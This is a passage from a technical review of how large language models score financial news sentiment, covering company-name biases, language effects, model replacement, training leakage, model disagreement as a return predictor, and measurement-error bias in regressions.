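| Web, 2015 to September 2021 | 0.251% | 0.310% | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, same period | 0.107% | 0.138% | 0.017 |
| Web, October 2021 to 2022 | 0.163% | 0.111% | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, same period | 0.061% | 0.122% | 0.064 |

GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so look-ahead bias could have raised returns only in the first two rows. Yet in those rows the strategy did better when company names were removed from the headlines. Glasserman and Lin conclude that the distraction effect lowered returns more than look-ahead bias raised them. For the later period, the evidence is weak and the two sets of headlines give opposite results.

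In Glasserman and Lin's Thomson Reuters data up to September 2021, removing the company's name changed a positive or negative score to neutral for 10.2% of headlines and did the reverse for only 2.6%. The name therefore made GPT-3.5 more likely to give a positive or negative score. The scores it gave only because of the name were right about half the time (right for 5.2% of all headlines and wrong for 5.0%). Glasserman and Lin call this a kind of overconfidence and stress that the wrong scores lost 1.38% on average, though the right ones gained 1.41%. In the later period, 63% of these scores were right, so the name may sometimes have provided useful information.

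The web headlines show the opposite pattern, with 21.8% changing from neutral to positive or negative when the name was removed. But 94% of those new labels were wrong, which is so much worse than chance that there may be a problem with the data.

*Anonymization and Information Loss* instead suggests that anonymising text removes useful information. It used earnings calls from after the models' training data ended, and hid numbers, dates and places as well as names. GPT-4o mini's sentiment scores for the original and anonymised calls had a correlation of about 0.86. The original scores were somewhat more closely related to the share's return around the call, and they kept most of their explanatory power when both scores were in the same regression.

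Another result in the study makes it doubtful that the missing information was the company's identity. One method of anonymising replaced names with placeholders, and GPT-4o mini could still identify the company in 67% of the calls. The other method also rewrote the text when necessary, and identification fell to 9%. If identity were the main loss, the second method should have done worse, but the two did about equally well in a test on credit-rating downgrades. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with a 4.7-point higher probability of a downgrade under the first method, 4.9 points under the second, and 6.1 points with the original text. Restoring only the numbers and dates to the first version raised the figure to 5.8, and so did restoring only the names of companies, people and groups. Names may help the model follow who did what, even if they bring in no outside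 knowledge.

Including a company's name in the prompt can also change how much models disagree. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024) had seven models rate about 10,000 passages from Japanese companies' results from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company's name in the prompt and once without it. The table gives the effect of adding the name for six of the models, all since superseded. The seventh, Qwen2 7B, gave usable answers for fewer than a fifth of the passages.

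| Model | Scores raised | Scores lowered | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 4.8% | +0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.7% | 16.9% | −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 8.8% | −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.3% | 4.2% | +0.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 4.5% | +0.04 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.0% | 16.2% | −0.14 |

Adding the company's name to the prompt raised GPT-4o's level relative to Claude 3 Haiku's by 0.22 points. A third of GPT-3.5's scores changed, but the changes nearly cancelled out. Some of these changes may be random, because Nakagawa and colleagues asked each question only once. The test may also understate the effect of names, because leaving the name out of the prompt didn't always hide the company. The sample passage in their paper, for example, mentions Nissan.

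GPT-4o also tended to give higher scores to companies whose shares had recently done well, while GPT-3.5 tended to give them lower scores. Effects like these are part of the text-specific disagreement $e$ in the equation from the first section, so adjusting for level or responsiveness would not remove them.

Swapping one name for another avoids the problem of an odd placeholder. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) did this in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, using sentence templates whose wording already determines the right label. They inserted the names of 1,200 companies and ran the sentences through 16 open-weight models. The tasks were sentiment, financial risk, regulatory violations and product quality. Google scored highest, at +0.82, and Venezuela's state oil company PDVSA lowest, at −0.59.

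For each template, the study subtracts the average score across companies and divides by the standard deviation, so these figures don't show how far a name moves a sentiment score. If a model gives most companies between 0.69 and 0.71 for the same sentence, a difference of 0.01 can be a whole standard deviation. The results are good evidence that names move scores in consistent directions, but the effects could be small.

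Some practitioners now try to correct for the effect. The trading system in *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* by Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) adjusts each score for the model's prior lean towards the company. They note that testing on news published after the training data ends limits look-ahead bias but does not remove the distraction effect.

### English and other languages

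A classifier may also behave differently in languages that its labelled examples didn't cover. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) examined 12,933 answers from three AI services to questions about 20 brands and their industries, in eight languages. A multilingual classifier related to the RoBERTa tweet classifier scored the answers. The score was 0 if "neutral" was the most probable class. Otherwise, it was the probability of the most probable class, multiplied by −1 if that class was "negative".

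English answers received 591 of the 668 negative scores but made up only an eighth of all answers. The classifier scored 36.5% of them as negative, compared with 0.7% of the rest. In a statistical model that also included brand, provider and prompt, language accounted for 26.49% of the variance. When Żatuchin removed the English answers and refitted the model, that share fell to 5.07%. Removing any one of the other languages instead left it between 26.8% and 28.0%.

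The estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes English. However, the difference between 26.49% and 5.07% does not measure the effect of English, because both numbers are shares of the total variance, which fell by 65% when the English answers were removed. Such shares can be misleading. Brand's share, for example, rose from 1.46% to 2.23% even though the variance due to brand fell by almost half.

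The scores can't show why the languages differ. The services may have given more critical answers in English, or the classifier may detect criticism better in English, the only one of the eight languages in its labelled sentiment data. The classifier was trained on tweets but was used here to score long answers. It processed at most the first 2,000 characters of each, so the scores may also differ because the answers began differently in each language.

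The score depends only on the winning class, so even a small difference between languages in the classifier's probabilities could move an answer from negative to 0. Translating the English answers into the other languages and scoring them again would help to tell the explanations apart. If the translations were scored as neutral, the classifier would be the likely cause, but human readers would still have to check whether the translations were as critical as the originals.

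Elbouanani and colleagues did use translated sentences, checked by native speakers, but they tested prompted models and measured a different outcome. On their standardised measure, the average strength of the name effects was 0.203 in English, 0.085 in Chinese and 0.088 in Russian. The favoured and disfavoured groups were largely the same in all three languages. Language can therefore change how strongly names affect a model's scores even when the content is nearly constant, but these results provide little evidence about how positive the scores are overall.

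### Size, fine-tuning and preference training

Ideally, a researcher would take one base model, change a single step of its training, and score the same texts before and after. Regressing the new scores on the old ones would separate a uniform shift in the scores from a change in how strongly the model responds to differences in sentiment. None of the studies described here does this, and most report only accuracy.

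If fine-tuning improves a model's accuracy, the cause could be a shift in all its scores, a change in its responsiveness, or better reading of individual texts. In the first section's example, model B labelled three headlines neutral, positive and positive when the right labels were negative, neutral and positive. Subtracting 0.2 from all its scores would make every label correct without changing its responsiveness. Doubling its responsiveness would also raise its accuracy, from one correct label in three to two.

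*Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025) fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on up to 26,000 labelled financial sentences. Llama was competitive with earlier work after training on only a tenth of the data. It is unlikely to have learned much about finance from so few examples, and may mainly have learned where the annotators drew the line between neutral and positive, though the paper leaves this question open.

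Preference training can also teach a model a set of labels. It uses pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to give the preferred one. In *FinDPO* (2025), the preferred answer was the correct sentiment label, and the other was the model's own wrong answer or, if the model had been right, a random wrong label. *FinDPO* merged one dataset's five grades into three, so the training no longer rewarded the model for telling a mildly negative article from a strongly negative one. This could make the model less responsive at the extremes, but *FinDPO* didn't test for it.

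Elbouanani and colleagues come closest to the ideal comparison. Name effects were weaker in models trained to follow instructions than in base models, including in a matched pair of 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The effects were stronger in larger models than in smaller ones, with an average strength of 0.105 against 0.076. But the study standardises the scores separately for each model, which removes differences between models in the level of their scores and the size of their reactions. The results therefore mostly measure how consistently a name pushes the score in one direction. A larger model could appear more biased only because its small reactions to names are more regular.

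Nakagawa and colleagues suggest the opposite about size, that better models are less affected by names. Their data support this for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but the larger and smaller models from each company also differ in generation. Google's two models are from the same generation, and the name changed 16% of the larger model's scores and 12% of the smaller one's.

The causes are even less certain, because the developers of the leading models don't publish their training data. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that TEPCO, the Japanese power company, scores low because so much of the training text links it to the Fukushima nuclear disaster. They also attribute the preference for Western companies to training text that is mostly in English. Both explanations are plausible, and the same leanings appear in the base models, so instruction training can't be their only source. But nobody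 has tested whether a model trained without the Fukushima coverage would score TEPCO differently, or whether a different mix of languages would weaken the preference for Western companies. Nor has anyone tested whether providers' models disagree about technology or governance news because they were trained on different articles. Researchers could run such tests on models trained on public collections such as Dolma, though the results might not apply to the commercial models that most studies use.

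## Using sentiment scores to forecast

A score can be useful in a forecast even if it measures sentiment badly. A model that scored good news −1 and bad news 1 would get nearly every label wrong, but its scores could still help forecast returns, because a regression would give them a negative slope. The forecast does need the relation between the score and the outcome to stay stable.

That relation can change even if the model stays the same. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a US jobs report that beats expectations, which can be good for shares when inflation is falling but bad when the economy is overheating and investors fear higher interest rates. A model that scores the report as positive in both cases may be right about its tone. The review also describes an experiment in which a wealth management firm let people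 see the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page before betting on the US stock market. Only 51.5% of the bets were right, so better labels alone probably won't produce good forecasts.

### Standardised scores and fixed cut-offs

Standardising a model's scores means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. For the three example headlines in the first section, the scores from A and B both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, because standardising removes the differences in level and responsiveness. A linear regression adjusts for those differences anyway, so standardising doesn't improve its forecasts. It does let researchers compare slopes between models, because each slope becomes the change in return per standard deviation of the score.

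Decision trees are also unaffected by level and responsiveness, because they use only the order of the values. Neural networks can learn to adjust for both, but the scale of the scores may still matter after a short training run. A fixed cut-off doesn't adjust, so the first section's fund, which buys when A's score passes 0.2, would need a cut-off of 0.35 to make the same trades with B.

A backtest simulates the forecasts someone would have made in the past, so it should calculate the mean and standard deviation only from scores available at the time. Standardising each year separately also means the forecast can't use differences in average sentiment between years. If news was much worse in 2020 than in 2019, the scores for both years would still average 0.

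### Replacing the labelling model

Suppose a fund uses A's scores to forecast the next day's return, and the expected return is 0.5% per unit of true sentiment. The fitted equation, in per cent, is $0.625\,s_A - 0.0625$. The provider then retires A, and the fund puts B's scores into the same equation.

| True sentiment | Score from A | Forecast with A | Score from B | Forecast with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
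| −1 | −0.7 | −0.500% | −0.1 | −0.125% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.000% | 0.3 | 0.125% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.500% | 0.7 | 0.375% |

With B, the forecasts are too high on average and vary only half as much as they should. Scale alignment fixes both problems. B's scores follow $s_B = 0.3 + 0.4\theta$, so $\theta = (s_B - 0.3)/0.4$. Substituting this into A's equation, $s_A = 0.1 + 0.8\theta$, gives

$$s_A = 2s_B - 0.5$$

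which turns B's three scores into A's exactly.

Subtracting the average gap of 0.2 from B's scores would not be enough, because the gap is $0.2 - 0.4\theta$, which depends on the news. If the fund switched models in a month when true sentiment averaged 0.5, the average score wouldn't change. In a month with an average of −0.5, it would rise by 0.4. A fund that switched during good news could easily conclude that the two models were interchangeable.

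The fund therefore needs to score a set of texts with both models before A becomes unavailable. Standardising B's scores on the texts that arrive after the switch is a poor substitute. If the switch coincided with a market crash, terrible news would be typical of those texts and would get a standardised score near zero.

Noise makes the conversion harder to estimate. Suppose true sentiment has a variance of 1, and the text-specific errors $e$ are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in A's scores and 0.2 in B's. A regression of A's scores on B's would then have a slope of

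$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.4^2 + 0.2^2} = \frac{0.32}{0.20} = 1.6$$

instead of 2. The errors spread out B's scores without moving A's, which flattens the line. Regressing B on A and inverting the result errs in the other direction, with a slope of 2.5. The ratio of the two standard deviations gives the correct slope of 2, but only because noise makes up a fifth of the variance in both models.

A slope of 1.6 is still best for guessing how A would have scored a particular text, but it is wrong for the fund's forecasts. An equation fitted to A's noisy scores already has a flatter slope to allow for the noise, so converting with a flattened slope would shrink the forecasts a second time.

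A linear conversion may also fit badly. For the oil news described earlier, matching the means and standard deviations of GPT-4o and FinBERT would convert GPT-4o's median of 0.30 to 0.31, but FinBERT's median was 0.65. Matching percentiles would work better here, although heaping limits any conversion.

If the fund still has the old texts, it can avoid conversion by scoring them all with B and fitting a new equation. But B may have learned from its training data what happened to those shares.

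A model can also change without the user replacing it. Ludwig and colleagues cite work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling in which GPT-4o's answers to the same prompt changed from month to month, with no announced update. Rescoring a fixed set of texts every month would reveal such a change before it affected many forecasts.

### Benchmark accuracy and returns

Bisharat and Hean tested whether tools that label text more accurately also produce scores more strongly related to returns. They used their twelve tools to score the 2,264 PhraseBank sentences described earlier and 221 quarterly earnings releases that 15 large US companies published between 2022 and mid-2026.

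| Tool | Accuracy on PhraseBank | Mean score, releases | Standard deviation, releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | 54.3% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| VADER | 57.1% | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Loughran-McDonald | 64.3% | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 73.0% | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.3% | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.7% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| FinBERT-Tone | 91.7% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92.1% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
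| FinBERT | 97.2% | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| FinancialBERT | 98.9% | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| DistilRoBERTa-Financial | 99.7% | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa-Large-Financial | 99.9% | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The two most accurate classifiers, like FinBERT, learned from PhraseBank itself, which inflates their results. Qwen and FinBERT-Tone did not, so comparing those two is fairer, and their accuracies were statistically indistinguishable.

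Bisharat and Hean then calculated rank correlations between the scores and two outcomes. The first was the earnings surprise, the percentage gap between a company's earnings per share and analysts' average forecast. Several finance classifiers' scores correlated positively and significantly with it, and FinancialBERT's correlation was the strongest. The correlations for Mistral and Llama were positive but less precise. The tools did best on the 25% of releases with the most positive surprises and the 25% with the most negative.

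The second outcome was the share's return from the close on the announcement day to the next close. None of the twelve tools had a significant correlation with it. Adding Claude Opus 4.5 didn't change that, although it was much larger than the four open language models, which had between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

Bisharat and Hean conclude that better benchmark accuracy doesn't bring a stronger relation with returns, but their data can't rule one out. With 221 releases, a correlation has to be about 0.13 or more to be statistically significant, and correlations with daily returns are usually smaller. The releases were also similar in tone, since companies write them and tend to present their results favourably. The return window makes a relation still harder to detect, because it includes investors' first reaction when a company reports after the market closes but misses most of it when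 a company reports before the market opens, as JPMorgan Chase usually does.

The positive result on earnings surprises is also weak evidence for choosing one tool over another. The tests check whether each tool's correlation differs from zero, not whether it differs from another tool's, so one tool can pass and another fail even if the difference between them is due to chance.

### Gaps between labelling models and sampling noise

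Three other studies fed scores from different models into the same forecasting program and compared the forecast errors. Even large reported differences mean little unless they exceed what chance would produce.

*Mamba Outpaces Reformer in Stock Prediction with Sentiments from Top Ten LLMs* covers Apple shares over four weeks in April and early May 2025. Ten language models scored the same headlines, and two kinds of neural network, Mamba and Reformer, forecast the share price a minute ahead using one language model's scores at a time. Over the three trading days used for testing, Mamba's mean squared error ranged from 0.137 with Llama 3.3 70B's scores to 0.505 with Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

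With Reformer, though, Llama 3.3 70B came eighth out of ten, and Qwen Turbo came first. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.49, which could easily be chance with only ten models. Gemini and GPT-3.5 Turbo were at the bottom of both, so some of the difference between models may be real, but the study reports no repeated runs or error bars to help confirm this. The three test days contain 1,170 forecasts for each combination, but errors in neighbouring minutes are closely related, so the forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests.

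The study also doesn't compare the models with a forecast made without sentiment scores, such as one that the price will stay where it is. For a share at about $210 that moves 2% in a typical day, that forecast would have a squared error of about 0.05 per minute, ignoring overnight jumps, so it might well have beaten all ten models. Because the study filled the gaps between articles by interpolation, the score at a given minute depended partly on an article that hadn't yet appeared.

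In *Impact of LLMs News Sentiment Analysis on Stock Price Movement Prediction*, Siala, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) used three classifiers to score news about five large US companies from March 2022 to April 2025. They ran each combination ten times with different random starting values. On a separate set of labelled headlines, DeBERTa was 75% accurate, FinBERT 70% and RoBERTa 59%.

Siala and colleagues measured forecasts of whether a share would rise or fall by AUC, the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen rise above a randomly chosen fall. Guessing gives 0.5. With an LSTM, an older type of neural network, the average AUC was 0.564 for RoBERTa, 0.562 for FinBERT and 0.547 for DeBERTa. RoBERTa had the highest AUC even though it was the least accurate classifier. Without sentiment scores, the average was 0.545. If each average comes from ten runs, the standard error of the gap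 between two classifiers is about 0.02, larger than any of these gaps. Rerunning the network also doesn't show how much the result depends on the test period, which was only about 150 trading days.

Sentiment seemed to help much more in forecasting the size of the price change. It cut the average error of a network called PatchTST from 0.391 to between 0.208 and 0.251, depending on the classifier. But the LSTM had an error of 0.032 without sentiment. Every combination also had a relative error above 2, and on the usual definition anything above 1 is worse than always forecasting the average. The improvement from a classifier here may therefore not carry over to more accurate forecasts.

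The oil study, *Beyond Polarity*, used weekly average scores to forecast whether the price of US crude oil futures would rise the following week. It tested six combinations of scores on five successive periods. The last column below converts the reported accuracies into the number of weeks forecast correctly, assuming 51 weeks per period, which is consistent with all six accuracies.

| Scores used | Inputs | Average AUC | Standard deviation across periods | Correct weeks out of 255 |
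|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVantage | 4 | 0.569 | 0.035 | 125 |
| AlphaVantage and FinBERT | 9 | 0.620 | 0.067 | 133 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 | 0.589 | 0.101 | 131 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.634 | 0.056 | 137 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 3B | 22 | 0.597 | 0.044 | 148 |
| GPT-4o and FinBERT | 16 | 0.652 | 0.055 | 143 |

The fairest comparison is between GPT-4o and Llama, because both supplied the same eleven inputs. GPT-4o's AUC was 0.044 higher, but results varied so much between periods that the standard error of the gap is about 0.05. The number of weeks they forecast correctly differed by six out of 255, and chance alone would move either count by about eight. The ranking also depends on the measure, since GPT-4o and Llama together were right most often but came fourth on AUC. The forecasting program used decision trees, so differences in the scores' level and responsiveness can't explain the gaps.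 Even a real gap might not come from sentiment, because the inputs included ratings of intensity and uncertainty as well as positivity, and an intensity rating had the most influence on the best forecasts.

A much larger sample does show real differences. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave small language models the same prompt and 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. The models labelled each headline good, neutral or bad for the share price. The table shows how much the next day's return rose for each standard deviation increase in the score, with standard errors calculated from the reported t-statistics.

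| Labelling model | Rise in next-day return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base version | 0.353% | 0.022 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction version | 0.295% | 0.033 |
| DatedGPT, instruction version | 0.283% | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction version | 0.261% | 0.019 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 0.134% | 0.017 |
| ChronoGPT, instruction version | 0.058% | 0.026 |

The three models in the middle, which range from 0.261% to 0.295%, are too close to tell apart. The gap between the two versions of Llama 2 is far too big to be due to chance, even though one is just a further-trained version of the other. So the choice of labelling model can matter a great deal for a forecast, at least among small models, but measuring the difference reliably takes tens of thousands of headlines. The models' training data also ends at different dates, and some models may have learned how the shares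 performed after the headlines.

### Training leakage

Overlap between a model's training data and the data used to test its forecasts is called training leakage. Ludwig and colleagues give a formal condition for avoiding the bias it causes. Let $D_r$ be 1 if the researcher's sample includes text $r$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\ell_r$ be the loss from the forecast for that text, such as its squared error. Each text is either in the training data or not. Write $q_r$ for the probability of its actual status, and $q_{r|D}$ for the same probability given that the researcher sampled it. The test gives an unbiased picture if

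$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_r D_r\left(\frac{q_{r|D}}{q_r} - 1\right)\ell_r\right] = 0$$

The term in brackets is zero when texts in the researcher's sample are as likely as other texts to be in the training data. If the sampled texts are more likely to be in the training data, and the model performs better on texts it was trained on, the test will overstate the model's performance.

Whether the condition holds depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know how well a model does on an archive, and tests it on headlines drawn at random from that archive, meets the condition even if all the headlines were in the model's training data. Testing on those same headlines doesn't meet it if the goal is to forecast tomorrow's returns, because tomorrow's news can't be in the training data. The safest test of forecasting uses a model with fixed, published weights and only news that appeared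 after the weights were released.

Telling a model to ignore information from after a text's date doesn't seem to work. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of 10,000 headlines from 2019, and it completed 60 of them word for word. When they told it not to use later information, it completed 73. These are small fractions, but a model can have learned what happened to a share without being able to reproduce the headline. In another study they cite, Llama 2 mentioned Covid-19 in over a quarter of cases when asked to predict risks from earnings calls held in late 2019. Removing company names from headlines, as discussed earlier, also has drawbacks.

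Leakage makes backtests of different labelling models hard to compare. Suppose one model's training data ends in 2021 and another's in 2024, and a researcher tests both on news from 2022 to 2024. The second model may do better because it labels news more accurately or because it learned from its training data which shares went up.

DatedGPT, a family of twelve models with the same design and training data ending in successive years from 2013 to 2024, can be used to estimate how much results improve when a model may have seen the outcomes in training. Yan and colleagues first had each model score only headlines from the year after its training data ended, so it couldn't know the outcomes. A score one standard deviation higher went with a 0.283% higher return. When the 2024 model scored all the years, the figure was 0.330%, and the Sharpe ratio of a trading strategy based on the scores rose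 from 3.20 to 3.65. Some of the increase may come from the 2024 model being slightly better in general, since it had the highest average on language benchmarks among the versions they compared.

Yan and colleagues put the effect of leakage much higher, at 0.264%. To get this figure, they regressed returns on the leakage-free score $s^f$ and on the difference between the 2024 model's score $s^b$ and that score:

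$$r = \beta_1 s^f + \beta_2 (s^b - s^f) + \dots$$

This is the same as $r = (\beta_1 - \beta_2)s^f + \beta_2 s^b$, so $\beta_2$ is positive whenever the second score adds anything to the first. Two models with no knowledge of the future would also produce a positive $\beta_2$ if each made its own random errors, because two noisy scores together predict better than one. In one of the other model families, the supposed premium (0.401%) was larger than the total effect of the leaky score (0.327%). The increase from 0.283% to 0.330% is a better guide to how much leakage inflated the backtest.

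Even a modest bias can change which model looks best if it is larger for some models than others. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested eleven open models by having them trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500, using summaries of past prices instead of news. Qwen 2.5 14B ranked second by Sharpe ratio for 2010 to 2020, which its training data covers, but seventh for 2025, which the data doesn't cover. Li and colleagues then tried to subtract the effect of memory from each model's answers. In backtests on five large companies' shares, this cut Qwen's returns by 45% on average and those of Microsoft's Phi-4 by 19%. Most of the S&P 500 ranking carried over to 2025, however, and one year with one run per model can't show exactly how much of the change in ranking was due to memory.

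A fair comparison of two labelling models therefore uses only news from after the later of their two training cut-offs. For recent models, this leaves little data. The standard error for DatedGPT was 0.024% with eleven years of headlines and would be about 0.08% with one year. A study with one year of headlines could still show that the scores predict returns, but it could not distinguish between two models whose effects differ by 0.05%.

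### Disagreement as a predictor

Some researchers use the disagreement between models as a forecasting signal. Cheng and colleagues tested both the average and the dispersion of their six providers' next-day scores, after converting the scores to the prompt's five bands.

When average sentiment was one standard deviation higher, the next day's return tended to be 0.13% higher, with no lasting effect after that. Cheng and colleagues report, without giving figures, that each provider's scores had similar predictive power on their own. The choice of provider may therefore have mattered little for this forecast, even though the providers disagreed about individual headlines. The small size of the effect also helps explain why Bisharat and Hean found no effect. Next-day returns in their sample had a standard deviation of 6.2%, so an effect of 0.13% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.02.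 Detecting it reliably would take around 18,000 earnings releases.

Dispersion had no clear relation to the next day's return, but a one-standard-deviation increase in dispersion was associated with a 0.12% lower return over the rest of the week and a 0.33% lower one over the rest of the month. These estimates control for the average score, RavenPack's sentiment score, and fixed differences between companies and between days. The results were weaker when Cheng and colleagues measured dispersion with the labels or the raw scores instead of the five bands.

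They explain the result with an argument the economist Edward Miller made in 1977. When investors disagree about a share, the optimists buy it, but many pessimists can't easily bet against it. The price therefore reflects the optimists' view and later falls. If investors rely on different chatbots, disagreement between the models could lead the investors to disagree too.

If investors' use of chatbots causes the effect, dispersion should matter less when ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, is down. To test this, Cheng and colleagues matched the timing of news to outages listed on OpenAI's status page. Without an outage, a one-standard-deviation increase in dispersion was associated with a 0.16% lower return over the rest of the week. During outages, the effect was 67% smaller.

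The main alternative is that ambiguous news causes both the dispersion and the low returns. If a headline is unclear, models will score it differently and investors will disagree about it, whether or not they use chatbots. Miller's argument then applies as before. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2002 study, published two decades before ChatGPT, in which shares with more disagreement between analysts had lower returns. Both explanations predict their other findings, that the effect was stronger for small companies and volatile shares and that greater dispersion went with more trading.

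The outage result is evidence that ambiguity isn't the only explanation, because an outage doesn't make a headline any clearer. But a drop of two-thirds is surprisingly large, because investors can wait for ChatGPT to come back or use a competitor, and many presumably don't consult a chatbot about a given headline. Outages may also be more common at busy times, when the news and the trading are different. Comparing outage hours with the same hours on days without an outage would help to check this.

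A more direct test would use headlines from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If dispersion between today's models also predicts low returns in that period, investors' use of the models can't be the cause. Leakage would complicate the test, since models whose training data includes the outcome may agree more. Standardising each provider's scores first would also help, because the dispersion in Cheng and colleagues' regressions includes differences in level and responsiveness that are unrelated to how clear a headline is.

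Until someone runs such tests, ambiguous news seems at least as likely an explanation as investors' use of chatbots. The cause matters even if the only goal is a forecast. If it is ambiguity, the signal should persist when the labelling models change, as long as the new ones also disagree about unclear headlines. But if it is chatbot use, the signal will depend on which models investors use, and dispersion between models from 2023 and 2024 may already be out of date.

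## Using sentiment scores as measurements

Errors in sentiment scores carry over into every estimate that uses the scores as measurements. A plug-in estimate treats the scores as error-free. The size of its error depends partly on whether the score is a predictor or the outcome in the regression, because noise that shrinks a predictor's coefficient can be harmless in the outcome.

### The score as the explanatory variable

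Suppose a share's return depends on the true sentiment $\theta$ of a headline,

$$r = \alpha + \beta\theta + u$$

and a model's score is $s = \theta + e$, where $e$ is pure noise, unrelated to $\theta$ and $u$. A regression of the return on the score then has the slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)} = \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)+\mathrm{Var}(e)} = \beta\rho$$

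The fraction $\rho$ is the score's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from true sentiment. Models with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 give slopes of $0.8\beta$ and $0.5\beta$. If the true effect is 0.50% per unit of sentiment, a researcher using the first model will report about 0.40% and one using the second about 0.25%, from the same headlines and returns. Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". Collecting more headlines narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias.

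If the model also has a responsiveness of $b$, the slope becomes $\beta\rho/b$. When $\rho$ and $b$ are both 0.5, the two distortions cancel and the slope happens to equal $\beta$. Standardising the scores removes the effect of $b$ but not of the noise. The estimated effect per standard deviation is then $\sqrt{\rho}$ times what true sentiment would give. This factor is 0.89 and 0.71 for the two models.

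Labels can't have purely random errors of this kind. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) points out that a misclassified 1 is always labeled 0, and a misclassified 0 is always labeled 1, so the error depends on the true value. The paper also cites work by Battaglia and colleagues in which error rates below 1% caused substantial bias. Small error rates can have this effect when a label is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 headlines are truly alarming, and a model finds 7 of them but wrongly flags 7 others. The model is 99% accurate, but only half of the headlines it flags are alarming, so the estimated effect of alarming news is about half its true size.

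Errors can also make the coefficient too large. If a model learned from its training data which shares went up, it may score a headline too high when the return was unexpectedly good. The error is then positively correlated with $u$, which pushes the slope up.

### The score as the outcome

A researcher might instead ask what makes news more positive, such as a company's size or a change of chief executive. The score is now the outcome, and the covariate is some variable $w$. Write the score's total error as $\Delta = s - \theta$. Because $s = \theta + \Delta$, the slope from regressing $s$ on $w$ is

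$$\beta_{\text{plug-in}} = \beta + \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the slope from regressing the error $\Delta$ on $w$. Ludwig and colleagues present this as a known result from the 1990s. Pure noise has $\lambda = 0$, so it widens the confidence interval without biasing the estimate. A difference in level only changes the intercept. The bias comes from errors that vary with $w$.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example with two equally large groups. A model scores one group too high by $\delta/2$ and the other too low by $\delta/2$. Its average error is zero, but the measured gap between the groups is off by $\delta$. The effects of company names described earlier could easily produce this pattern. If a model scores well-known companies 0.05 too high and the rest 0.05 too low, its scores will show a gap of 0.10 between the two groups even when the news is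 equally positive about both.

Low responsiveness causes bias here too, because it turns $\beta$ into $b\beta$. This may partly explain why a model's labels nearly halved the coefficient on inflation in the US central bank minutes mentioned earlier, where the error coefficient was −0.038.

A model can therefore label most posts correctly and still give a wrong estimate. Suppose that half of the posts about each of two companies are positive, and that two models each label 90% of each company's posts correctly. The first model's mistakes are balanced, so its estimate is 50% positive for both companies. The second model mislabels only negative posts for one company and only positive posts for the other. Its estimates are 60% and 40%, a difference of 20 points between companies that have the same share of positive posts.

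Ludwig and colleagues prove more generally that a model's labels are safe to use in any regression only if they match the trusted reading of every text. Guaranteeing that no score is off by more than $\delta$ limits the error, but the gap between two group averages could still be wrong by up to $2\delta$, which is 0.2 if $\delta$ is 0.1.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports the same problem in real data. The paper repeats an education study with outcome scores from different language models. The estimated effect of the teaching programme was positive and significant with every model, but its size varied substantially. A model's correlation with the human scores didn't reliably predict the size or even the direction of its bias.

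### How far estimates move with the model and the prompt

Ludwig and colleagues tested how much these choices matter for financial news. They had five OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions of GPT-4o and two small versions of GPT-5) label 2019 headlines about roughly 6,000 listed companies as positive, negative or neutral for the company. They used nine prompts that varied the reply format, the role given to the model, and whether it was told to think carefully or step by step. For each of the 45 combinations of model and prompt, they regressed the companies' share returns over 1, 5 and 10 days on the labels. The table shows how much the coefficients varied across combinations.

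| Label and period | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 1 day | −2.48 | −0.22 | 0.08 |
| Positive, 5 days | −1.79 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Positive, 10 days | −1.58 | 0.64 | 1.19 |
| Negative, 1 day | 0.09 | 0.86 | 3.47 |
| Negative, 5 days | −0.20 | 1.08 | 2.33 |
| Negative, 10 days | −0.13 | 1.16 | 2.51 |

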